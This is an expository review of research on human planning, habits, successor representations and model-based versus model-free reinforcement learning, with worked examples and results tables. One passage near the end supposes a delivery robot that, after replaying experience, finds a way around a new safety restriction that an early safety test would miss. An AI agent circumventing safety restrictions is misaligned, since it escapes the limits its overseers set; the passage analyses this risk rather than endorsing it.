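Other experiments support the idea that people limit the effort they put into planning. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes work in which people stopped exploring unpromising sequences of choices. In another task, people traced the most rewarding path through a moving lattice of discs. When they had to limit their effort, they tended to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, while keeping their calculations precise.

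### What practice changes

Practice can make planning easier to combine with other tasks. In the experiment by Economides and colleagues, people who had practised the two-step game for two days planned as much when they also had to remember numbers as when they didn't. In another group, which practised with the numbers from the beginning, $w$ rose over three days by 0.32 in the blocks with numbers and by 0.11 in the blocks without.

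These players may not have been planning in the full sense. They could have learned a simple rule, such as crediting the other first option whenever a win followed a rare transition, which would produce much the same choices without look-ahead. Practice doesn't always increase apparent planning. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that the balance stayed about the same over repeated sessions of the two-step task, and suggests that players may have lost motivation because planning did not raise their earnings.

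In a more complex game, practice seems to make people plan further ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ unfinished positions, far too many to work through or memorise.

The researchers fitted a program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by their patterns, searches the most promising continuations first, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They defined planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves the program found. This measure is indirect, but the program also predicted how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at.

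Thirty people played five sessions and planned more deeply in each successive one. Their average Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. People's judgement of the patterns themselves became slightly worse. Among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app, planning depth and quality of judgement both increased with experience. In both groups, experienced players' deeper planning was not due to taking longer over their moves.

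When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

The value of computation may explain how practice can produce habit in a rat, effortless planning in the two-step game and deeper planning in a board game. Practice makes stored values more reliable, which reduces the benefit of planning, but it can also reduce the effort each step of planning takes. When a rat presses one lever for one food, the same response keeps working, so planning soon adds little. In the two-step game the rewards keep changing, so planning remains useful. But the game has only two steps, so players who plan more efficiently have spare capacity for another task but cannot look further ahead. A board game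 offers new positions and many possible moves, so players can use the same gain in efficiency to search deeper. No single experiment has tested this whole explanation, but Economides and colleagues gave part of it when they noted that their players had practised a changing pattern of rewards instead of one fixed link between action and reward.

Practised habits can also remain hidden while people act on their goals. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which key to press for each of four symbols. Some practised for 4,000 trials over four days and others for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped two of the correct keys. When people had to respond very quickly, those with long practice pressed the old keys more often than the others. With more than 0.6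 seconds to respond, the two groups performed alike. A test that allows plenty of time may therefore miss a habit that would control behaviour under time pressure.

### Learning how much to plan

People also adjust how much they plan as they learn its benefits and drawbacks. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) asked people to guide a spider through a maze of grey circles, each hiding a gain or a loss. Players could click a circle to see its value before moving, but each click lost them points. The researchers counted each click as a step of planning.

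They recruited 208 people and assigned them to four versions of the game. The hidden values ranged either from −1,000 to 100 or from −6 to 6, and a click cost either 1 point or 5. Over 35 rounds the average numbers of clicks were:

| Hidden values | Click costs 1 point | Click costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 5.69 | 5.58 |
| −6 to 6 | 2.59 | 0.64 |

As the game went on, people clicked more when the stakes were high and less when they were low. The price of a click made a clear difference only at low stakes, which makes sense because avoiding a loss of 1,000 is worth either price. The researchers left out 15 people who never clicked, although never clicking may have been sensible in the version with small values and expensive clicks. Clicking is a visible way to buy information, and people may not control their private thinking in the same way.

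He and colleagues then compared several explanations of how people learned this. The results favoured a model in which people reward themselves for useful planning before they see how the round turns out. The reward after each click is how much better the best path now looks than the path the player would otherwise have taken, so a click that leaves the best path unchanged gives no reward. If a click reveals a loss of 1,000 on the intended path and a safe alternative exists, the reward is large and the model becomes more likely to plan in future.

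People may also learn which kind of reasoning to trust in moral decisions. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports an experiment in which some people saw good outcomes from weighing costs and benefits, and others saw good outcomes from following moral rules. A model that learns which decision strategy works best described 79% of the first group but only 19% of the second, most of whom seemed to learn about the particular actions instead.

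The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from chess games that people chose to play online. Researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain from thinking in each position across 12.5 million of these games. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount that players spent more time on positions where thinking helped more, and that this pattern was stronger among better players. The study did not control which positions players faced.

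There is still no detailed theory of how people plan a chess move. Kuperwajs and colleagues also note that theories of when to plan usually include a simple penalty for each step of thinking, while people may instead face a firm limit on how much they can hold in memory. People also plan when they don't have to choose. Experiments have found signs of mental simulation when people receive a reward and while they rest between trials, so even a quick choice may depend on earlier planning.

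## What is the successor representation, and do people use it?

Besides planning and using cached values, a person could store predictions of where each situation usually leads and separately track what those situations are worth. Peter Dayan introduced this idea, called the successor representation, in 1993. It is a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each state from each possible starting state. The agent combines the table with current rewards to calculate values. This takes little more computation than looking up cached values, yet an agent that chooses this way can pass many of the tests psychologists use to detect planning.

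### From predicted visits to values

Researchers call the table the successor matrix, $M$. It has one row and one column for every state. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to $s'$ if it starts in $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$:

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less, as it does with later rewards. If $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$, the value of starting in $s$ is

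$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

The agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by what a visit is worth, and adds up the results. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper, shows why this equals the usual sum of future rewards. Let $T$ hold the chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the agent's policy. Then

$$V=R+\gamma TR+\gamma^2T^2R+\dots=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots)R=MR,$$

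where $I$ stands for the visit to the starting state itself. A planner has to work through such a series of steps when it chooses. A successor agent has already added them up, so it needs only one quick calculation for each option. In return it needs more memory. In a building with 100 rooms, an agent could store 100 cached values, but $M$ would have 10,000 entries.

### How an agent learns the table

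An agent can learn $M$ just by moving around, even if there are no rewards. After going from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the whole row for $s$:

$$M(s,\cdot)\leftarrow M(s,\cdot)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',\cdot)-M(s,\cdot)\right]$$

The dot stands for every column, and $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row of zeros with a 1 in the column for $s$. The part in square brackets is a prediction error. A model-free learner updates its cached values with an error of the same form, $R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. The model-free learner predicts future reward, while the successor agent predicts future visits to each state and learns the reward in each state separately.

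Suppose an agent walks from room 1 to room 3 and then to room 5, where the walk ends. There is no discounting, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 1, so each update replaces the old row. After the first walk, each room's row includes only that room. After the second, the row for room 3 also includes room 5, but the row for room 1 includes only rooms 1 and 3. The row for room 1 doesn't include room 5 until the third walk.

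Researchers have usually assumed that people learn this way. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that this assumption had largely not been tested against alternatives such as eligibility traces, which let one step update the rows of several earlier rooms.

### An example with six rooms

Now suppose the agent also knows that room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6. Room 5 is worth 10 points, room 6 is worth 1, and the other rooms are worth nothing. After enough walks, the rows for the first four rooms are:

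| Starting room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of room 1 is $1\times10=10$ and the value of room 2 is $1\times1=1$, so the agent prefers room 1.

Suppose the two rewards swap, and the agent discovers this on walks that begin in rooms 3 and 4. It now records 1 point for room 5 and 10 for room 6. The table has not changed, but the value of room 1 is now 1 and the value of room 2 is 10. The agent switches its preference to room 2 without walking from room 1 or room 2 again.

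Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations. The agent again sees this only on walks that start in those two rooms. It updates their rows and correctly values room 3 at 1 and room 4 at 10. But the row for room 1 still contains a visit to room 5, so the agent values room 1 at 10 and room 2 at 1, and wrongly chooses room 1.

A model-free agent fails both tests because it has not walked from room 1 or room 2 since the change. A planner passes both. In the second, it combines the old step from room 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6 to work out that room 1 now leads to 1 point.

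The devaluation test and the two-step task both change what an outcome is worth. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that an agent with a successor representation would look goal-directed in both. So a rat that stops pressing a lever for a spoiled food has not necessarily planned.

### Old choices built into the table

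The table also depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. Suppose room 3 has a second door to an empty room 7, and the route from room 2 is now worth 12 points. The agent has learned to go from room 3 to room 5 and no longer uses the other door, so its table contains no visits from room 1 to room 7. Then 20 points appear in room 7, and the agent learns this without walking there from room 1.

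Room 1 now offers the best route, but the agent values it at $1\times10+0\times20=10$ and chooses room 2. Researchers call this test policy revaluation. As in reward revaluation, only a reward has changed, but the agent must also change a later choice on the route to benefit from it.

The influence of past behaviour may explain an old result with rats. Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze in trials that ended where food would later appear. These rats then learned to reach the food better than rats that had been removed from various places in the maze. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced the pattern with simulated successor agents. How the agents explored changed the tables they learned, which affected how quickly they found the reward. A successor representation could therefore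 produce the rats' behaviour, although other kinds of map might too.

### What people do when rewards or routes change

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people on a version of the six-room problem. People saw two sequences of three pictures, one ending in 10 dollars and the other in 1 dollar. They then saw new sequences that began with the middle pictures. In one condition the two rewards had swapped, and in the other each middle picture now led to the other's final picture. People then said which starting picture they preferred. They had not seen the starting pictures since the change, so someone using only cached values would have kept the old preference.

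According to Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people did much better than chance in both conditions but were far from perfect. They adapted slightly better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A mixture of planning and cached values does not easily explain this difference, because planning can handle both changes and cached values can handle neither. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine planning with a successor representation, which would help only when rewards changed. Planning would explain why people had some success when transitions changed.

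People might instead plan, but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. Policy revaluation can test this because only the rewards change. A planner that learns rewards quickly should do well, while a successor agent with its old policy should fail. In a second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues found that people did worse on policy revaluation than on ordinary reward revaluation, which favoured the successor account.

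### Repairing the table

The successor representation might also explain why prediction errors in the striatum seemed to reflect planning as well as cached values. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used simulations to find out how much apparent planning could be built on learning from such errors.

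The researchers based their tests on Tolman's maze experiments. In one test, a simulated agent explored a maze at random and was then repeatedly placed at a spot where it found a reward. Back at the start, an agent using the successor representation took the shortest path to the reward on its first attempt. A model-free learner could not do this, even when the researchers let it look one step ahead.

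In another test, the agent learned a path to a reward, and then a barrier blocked the path. The researchers placed the agent next to the barrier so that it could discover the change, then returned it to the start. The agent headed towards the barrier again because it had updated only the row for the place beside the barrier.

Russek and colleagues solved this problem by having the agent store the one-step transitions, $T$, and work out the table afresh before each choice:

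$$M=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

This gives the same result as the long sum of steps. Once the agent learned about the barrier, the change affected every row at the next choice, and the agent took the detour. But $T$ still included the agent's old choices at each junction, so when a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze it had learned to avoid, the agent kept heading for the smaller one.

This remaining weakness depends on Russek and colleagues' assumption that the cortex predicts future states before the striatum adds information about rewards. The agent therefore could not use the new rewards to work out which choices to expect. If the brain can use rewards earlier in the calculation, it need not have this weakness.

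Their other fix was replay. Between choices, the agent drew past transitions from memory and used them to update its table as if they were happening again. This version kept a row for each pair of state and action. Each update used the best next action given current rewards, rather than the one the agent had taken. After replaying 10,000 transitions, the agent found the route to the larger reward.

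The simulations gave these results:

| Agent | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values, no replay | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor table learned only from experience | passes | fails | fails |
| Successor table recomputed before each choice | passes | passes | fails |
| Successor table with enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
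| Cached values with enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Full planner | passes | passes | passes |

Each agent's failures come from how it works, so changing its learning rate or any other setting would not fix them. The simulations show that learning from prediction errors can produce behaviour as flexible as planning in these tests, but they don't test whether people learn this way.

Replay is plausible because recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, show it repeating earlier sequences of activity during rest and sleep. The theory predicts that people who have too little rest for replay, or who are occupied with a difficult task in the meantime, will become worse at transition and policy revaluation but still adapt to changed rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that used replay only to update cached values would lose all three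 abilities.

A different kind of table could explain why people partly succeed when transitions change. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an agent that tracks how the table's entries are related and how uncertain it is about them. When it learns something about room 3, it can also adjust its predictions for room 1. In simulations, it showed the same partial success as people, without replay.

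### Balancing the table against planning

The 2017 task shows little about how a person's strategy changes over time, because each test choice requires a lot of training. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025) used a game that tested people repeatedly. One hundred people each played 200 rounds. In each round, they sailed to one of two islands and picked one of the two merchant boats there, hoping for treasure. Between rounds, one of the four boats visited the player at home and showed whether it had treasure. The player did not choose an island for these visits, so model-free learning could not use the result to update an island's cached value.

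A planner values an island by the better of its two boats, while a successor agent uses an average of the two, weighted by how often it has picked each. A planner therefore responds to a visiting boat mainly when the island's other boat has recently given no reward, while a successor agent responds mainly when it has been picking the visiting boat. People's next choices showed both patterns.

The chances of finding treasure changed every 8 to 12 rounds. Suppose the two boats at island A find treasure 15% and 85% of the time, and those at island B 32.5% and 67.5%. A player learns to take the second boat at either island. After some changes, the second boat was still better at both islands. For example, its chances might drop to 67.5% at A and rise to 85% at B. A successor agent would then correctly switch to island B.

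Other changes made the old preferences wrong. The boats at A might now pay 67.5% and 32.5%, and those at B 85% and 15%. An agent that still expected to take the second boats would value A at 32.5% and B at 15%. It would choose A, even though the best boat was at B.

People relied more on the successor representation when it was likely to be accurate. Its weight relative to planning was 0.60 after changes that left the old boat preferences correct (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71), and 0.34 after changes that made them wrong (0.20 to 0.50). The estimated weight was higher in the first case for 93 of the 100 people, although the method partly based each person's estimate on the rest of the group. Cached values made a smaller contribution, which did not change significantly. Arbitration may therefore include choosing how to predict the future, as well as whether to predict it.

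### A large experiment with a different result

Musial and colleagues tested 520 people who drank alcohol, half of whom had high-risk drinking habits. They searched for hidden cash in a virtual flat or for drinks in a virtual bar. Each part of the task began with 24 trials, and the first four guided people along each of the four possible paths. People then had nine trials that started partway along the paths, where they could discover a change. Finally, they chose again from the beginning.

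The 130 low-risk drinkers in the flat adapted far better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. When transitions changed, they switched paths about as rarely as in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. Across all 520 people, there was a small amount of success with changed transitions.

This fits a successor representation, but people did about as well in policy revaluation as in reward revaluation. An ordinary successor agent should have found policy revaluation much harder. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have built their tables as if all the available choices were equally likely. In the example with room 7, the entry for room 1 in such a table would contain half a visit to room 5 and half a visit to room 7. When 20 points appeared in room 7, the value of room 1 would rise from 5 to 15, more than the 12 points available through room 2. People could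 have formed such a table during the four guided trials.

The results could also come from planners who learn rewards faster than transitions. A version of the equal-choice table that tracked only a few important states fitted the choices of the low-risk drinkers in the flat somewhat better than such a planner. People also responded about 50 milliseconds faster after a change in transitions than after a change in rewards, which is hard to explain if they were planning in both cases. Musial and colleagues think a mixture of an equal-choice table and cached values is most likely, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data and could not rule out the planner. Giving people more practice with the changed transitions could help distinguish the two explanations, because practice should improve a planner's choices but not a successor agent's.

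The researchers found that high-risk drinkers relied no more on a successor representation than the other group did. They had expected a difference because the representation's failures resemble habits. In the virtual bar, both groups seemed to rely less on the successor representation and more on cached values.

### Other evidence and rival explanations

Different measures of the same people's behavior can suggest different strategies. In 2024, *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* described an experiment in which people learned their way around a virtual museum whose rooms were grouped into wings. A successor representation best explained how quickly they responded, but a model that explicitly represented the wings best explained which way they chose to go. People may use stored predictions to anticipate what comes next without basing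 all their decisions on them.

The successor representation does not always fit people's choices well. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, published in 2026, compared several explanations of how people learned mazes within arm's reach. Mixtures of planning and cached values explained their choices better than two agents that used the successor representation, one of which recomputed its table from learned transitions.

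Memory for individual events may also produce the pattern that Momennejad and colleagues found. Giallanza and colleagues simulated a network that stored each experience along with what had happened just before it. In a new situation, the network retrieved similar experiences and chose based on their outcomes. It reproduced people's results in the 2017 task without storing a successor table. The difference between reward and transition revaluation is good evidence against a simple mixture of planning and cached values, but it doesn't show which alternative people use.

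*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) examined recordings from the rodent subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. A successor representation that accounted for the animals' movement habits described the cells' activity more accurately than a model based only on space. Part of the brain's map may therefore reflect where an animal is likely to go next, though this does not establish that the animal uses the map to calculate values.

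### New goals, old routes

The successor representation suggests that an AI agent could accept new goals immediately but still rely on routes it learned under an old policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the method can give values for any set of rewards without further planning, as long as the policy stays fixed. Developers could therefore change the agent's goals without retraining its predictions.

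People sometimes behave in a similar way. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025), Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues asked 38 people to choose cities where they could collect gems to sell. Each city had fixed numbers of three types of gem, and the prices changed between trials. Two of the four cities were best for all the prices people saw in training. The researchers then introduced new prices that made the other two cities best.

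People still chose one of the old best cities on 69% of trials with new prices, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 93% of those trials, they picked whichever of the old best cities paid more at the new prices, so they were not simply repeating themselves. An agent would behave this way if it stored what its successful strategies produced, calculated how much each was worth under the new goal, and ignored the alternatives.

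Reusing the old cities would have earned people only slightly fewer points. Based on the prices and gem numbers in the experiment, always choosing the better old city would earn 165 points per trial, compared with 180 for always choosing the best city. Some people may also have forgotten what the neglected cities contained. People who remembered those contents less accurately tended to reuse the old cities more, with a correlation of 0.49.

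An artificial agent might have the same limitation, with more serious consequences. Suppose a delivery robot responds to each new request by looking up which of its usual routes passes the requested room. If it finds a corridor closed during one delivery, it may still set off towards that corridor from other parts of the building. It may also ignore a shortcut it never used in training. This is an inference from how successor agents work, since none of these experiments tested such a robot.

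The robot represents an outcome and uses predictions to choose how to reach it, so it meets much of the definition of an explicitly goal-directed agent. But because it relies on old routes, it would be less likely than a planner to find a way around a new safety restriction. That protection could disappear if the robot replayed its experiences between deliveries, because it could then discover a new route without acting in the building again. A safety test run right after the restriction was introduced might therefore miss what the robot would do the next day.

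## Are there really two systems?

Most critics of the two-system picture accept that people sometimes consider consequences and sometimes repeat old responses, but they dispute that a pattern of choices shows which process produced it. In the two-step task, researchers have usually taken the planner's pattern as evidence of a model-based system and the habit pattern as evidence of a model-free one. But both patterns can arise in other ways, for example from a successor representation.

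### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues simplified the two-step task to make planning more worthwhile and found that the simpler version could mislead researchers. They simulated a model-free learner that did not use the transitions, yet its stay-probability plot still showed the interaction between reward and transition that researchers associate with planning.

The false pattern comes from the values the learner has already cached when a trial begins. Suppose the pink screen currently pays 80% of the time and the blue screen 20%, so that choice 1 is better. Once the learner's cached values reflect this, choice 1 has a much higher value, and the learner will probably repeat it whatever happens next. Choice 1's rewards mostly follow common transitions, and its rare transitions lead to the blue screen, which usually pays nothing. A planner tends to stay after both kinds of trial.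 The model-free learner also stays after them, but only because choice 1 already had the higher cached value.

Researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether the previous choice was the better one, which removed the false interaction in Akam and colleagues' simulation. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, produced the same false pattern by fixing the chances of reward at 80% and 20%, and removed it by setting both to 50%. In the original game, the effect is so small that Akam and colleagues did not think it affected the published results with people.

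Two other strategies are harder to detect. Akam and colleagues called one of them "reward-as-cue". An agent using it treats the result of the last trial as a signal, much as a driver treats a traffic light. It stores separate values for the two first choices after each possible signal and updates them by ordinary model-free learning. Over many trials it learns these rules:

| Result of the last trial | Next first choice |
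|---|---|
| Reward on the pink screen | Choice 1 |
| No reward on the pink screen | Choice 2 |
| Reward on the blue screen | Choice 2 |
| No reward on the blue screen | Choice 1 |

If choice 1 leads to the blue screen by a rare transition and the agent wins there, it switches to choice 2, as a planner would. But it never predicts which screen a choice will lead to. Its rules are habits, and they keep working when the odds on the two screens swap. In the simplified game, these rules also win more often than ordinary model-free learning, so an agent has a reason to learn them.

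The reward-as-cue agent passes both the standard analysis and the corrected one because they use only the previous trial. Analyzing earlier trials as well distinguishes it from a planner. Those trials have a gradually fading influence on a planner, but none on this agent once it has learned its rules.

The other strategy, which Akam and colleagues called "latent-state", passes that test too. The agent assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden states, one in which the pink screen pays better and one in which the blue screen does. It uses each result to update the probability of each state. If it starts undecided and wins on the pink screen, the probability that pink is better becomes

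$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8.$$

A second win there raises the probability to about 0.94, and a loss then brings it back to 0.8. (The agent also allows for a small chance that the odds have just swapped, which this example leaves out.) The agent then applies a fixed rule, usually picking choice 1 if pink is probably better and choice 2 if blue probably is.

This agent gathers evidence over many trials, so its choices depend on the past in much the same way as a planner's. It also won about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting a model of each strategy to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent. A person usually plays about 200 trials.

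A commuter might do something similar after years of driving to work. They may only check whether it is rush hour and then take the route that usually works best at that time, without comparing routes each morning. This requires some knowledge of the world, but no prediction of where each turn leads.

Akam and colleagues doubted that these strategies explain most of the results with people. Players usually know how the game works, and in 200 trials they have little chance to discover the regularity that the strategies rely on. The strategies are more plausible in animals that have trained for weeks. The strategies might also explain why the practised players in Economides and colleagues' experiment still looked like planners while remembering numbers. An artificial network that practises for millions of trials would have even more opportunity to learn them.

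### Reversing the transitions

Researchers can make both strategies fail by occasionally reversing the transitions. Suppose choice 1 begins to lead mainly to the blue screen. A player who has just won on the pink screen should now pick choice 2, and a planner does so once it has learned the new transitions. The reward-as-cue and latent-state agents still pick choice 1, because their rules link a win on the pink screen to that choice.

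If the transitions keep reversing, the location of recent rewards no longer shows which first choice is better. An agent could still avoid planning by tracking the four possible combinations of rewards and transitions and learning a response to each. This would be much more complicated, so reversing the transitions makes planning harder, but not impossible, to imitate.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, trained 17 mice on a game of this kind and analysed about 230,000 trials. The mice adapted somewhat faster to reversals in the transitions than to reversals in the rewards. The researchers also ran a version with fixed transitions, and the mice behaved so differently in the two versions that they probably used different strategies.

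A mixture of model-based and model-free control explained the mice's choices best, but only after the researchers added several other influences. The mice forgot about options they had not taken, tended to repeat choices from several trials back, and learned about particular movements as well as the choices those movements expressed. The planner's pattern also changes in this game. A common transition is now evidence that the choice leads to the planner's target, which makes the planner more likely to repeat it. A test for only the usual interaction on the previous trial would have found no significant sign of planning in these mice.

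### Plans that look like habits

Someone who plans with mistaken beliefs can look partly habitual. Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea while studying something else. In an experiment on habits, they found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in ways that neither kind of learning could explain, and concluded that the players had misunderstood the game. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* later set out the full argument, and *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a blog post about that work, recounts how the idea began.

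They rewrote the instructions as a story about either magic carpets or spaceships, which gave a reason for the rare transitions. The chances of each transition and reward were the same as in the original task. A conference poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, compared the fitted values of $w$, the weight on planning, with those from earlier experiments:

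| Version of the game | People | Median $w$ | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues' original | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues' repeat of it | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Feher da Silva and Hare then simulated agents that always planned but had wrong beliefs about the game. One agent believed a certain first choice was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned much more from common transitions than from rare ones, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The standard analyses misclassified both as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

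A short calculation shows how unequal learning rates can have this effect. Suppose every final option is worth 0.5 and the agent picks choice 1. If a common transition takes it to the pink screen and it wins, the winning option rises to $0.5+0.8\times0.5=0.9$. The two first choices are then worth

$$Q(1)=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78,\qquad Q(2)=0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=0.62.$$

The agent prefers to stay by 0.16. If a rare transition takes it to the blue screen instead, the value of the winning option there rises only to 0.6. Choice 1 is then worth 0.53 and choice 2 is worth 0.57, so the agent prefers to switch by 0.04. An ordinary planner's two preferences would be equally strong and cancel out on average. Here, a win makes the agent more likely to stay overall, which researchers would usually attribute to cached values.

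There is some evidence that real players plan with a wrong idea of the game. In the spaceship game, different opening displays could have the same meaning. A model-free learner stores values for the particular display it saw, so a reward should have less effect when a different display appears. But the effect was similar across displays with the same meaning, which is easier to explain if players were planning in this mistaken way.

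Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people given better instructions showed little or no simple model-free influence. They also found that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways.

But the new instructions may have raised $w$ by making planning easier, so a higher $w$ doesn't prove that players with ordinary instructions had been planning all along. Castro Rodrigues (2022) describes the new instructions as both more comprehensive and easier to understand. People who would otherwise have relied on cached values may therefore have switched to planning, which would fit the theories in which people plan more when it takes less effort.

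Ding's doctoral thesis also addressed these doubts about the model-free system, using brain imaging. Ding scanned a large number of people during the two-step task and found signals of both kinds of learning. The large sample is useful because Daw and colleagues scanned only 17 people. However, researchers find such signals by comparing brain activity with the prediction errors of simulated learners. A confused planner might have similar errors, so the scans don't entirely rule out Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation.

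### Do habits contain values?

Even if people have habits that operate without planning, those habits may not depend on cached values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many psychologists, from William James in 1890 to the present, have thought that habits form through repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. In 2016 Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a theory of such value-free habits.

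The difference is easy to express as two learning rules:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(s,a)\,],\qquad H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,1-H(s,a)\,].$$

The cached value $Q$ on the left moves towards the reward $r$, while the habit strength $H$ on the right moves towards 1 every time the agent performs the action, even if no reward follows.

The devaluation test cannot distinguish these rules, because both predict that a well-practised rat will keep pressing for spoiled food. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial comparing the two accounts, also notes that researchers in both traditions expect people to act on their past instead of their current goals.

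Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found evidence for learning by repetition. In her main task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the computer told them whether each answer was right. They learned two to six pictures at a time. With two, they could keep the answers in working memory, but with six they had to rely more on a slower kind of learning.

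If this slower learning used cached values, an error should make people less likely to press the same wrong key for that picture again. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided the one they had already tried more often. They did when there were few pictures. With six, they seemed to stop doing so in four of the five datasets with blocks that size. In two datasets, people's later errors were more often repeats of earlier ones.

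Collins fitted many models to seven datasets covering 594 people. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key a person pressed, right or wrong. The same kind of model also fit best in a version of the task with less reliable feedback.

A slow habit process that strengthens an action equally each time it is performed, whether or not it is rewarded, cannot learn anything useful by itself, and in simulations it performed at chance. But working memory favours actions that have recently succeeded. People therefore perform those actions more often, the habit process strengthens them most, and the combination looks like learning from reward.

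People in this task did not have to look several steps ahead, so cached values may still matter when a reward depends on a series of choices. But even in simple tasks, apparent value learning may partly be memory. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between four options that each gave 1 to 100 points. An automatically discovered program seemed to update the value of the chosen option gradually. The researchers could replace this gradual update with a simpler rule, in which the latest reward overwrites the old value.

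Supporters of a separate habit system can accept much of this. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues that habits and goals are separate systems that interact, and that a familiar context brings a response to mind directly. Such a habit does not need a cached value. The paper also cites evidence from several fields that habits do not depend on goals.

The model-free share in the two-step task would then be a poor measure of habit. A purely repetitive habit makes people more likely to repeat a choice after losses as well as wins. In Daw and colleagues' model, the small bonus for repeating the last choice captures some of this tendency, but the weight $w$, which sets the model-free share, does not.

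### Habits as sequences of actions

People also chain actions together. Someone tying their shoes makes one decision and then carries out the whole series. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that habits are sequences like this, and that a goal-directed process chooses between these sequences and single actions.

Suppose a player in the two-step task decides in advance to take choice 1 and then press left. A rare transition leads to the blue screen, but the player isn't paying attention to the screen, so they press left anyway and win. They learn only that this sequence led to money, and they repeat it. Researchers would see a first choice repeated after a rare transition and a reward, and would normally attribute it to cached values, even though the player was planning by choosing among whole sequences of actions.

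This account also predicts that someone who repeats their first choice out of habit will tend to repeat their second choice too, even if a different screen appears. Model-free learning about single actions does not predict this.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that the explanation depends on all wins looking the same. In the original game, each trial ends with money or no money, so a player can learn how often a sequence leads to money without remembering where the money was. They changed the rewards to range from −5 to 5 points. A player who learned the chance of each result in the same way would now have to track 11 outcomes and 44 probabilities, so remembering how many points each final option is worth is much easier.

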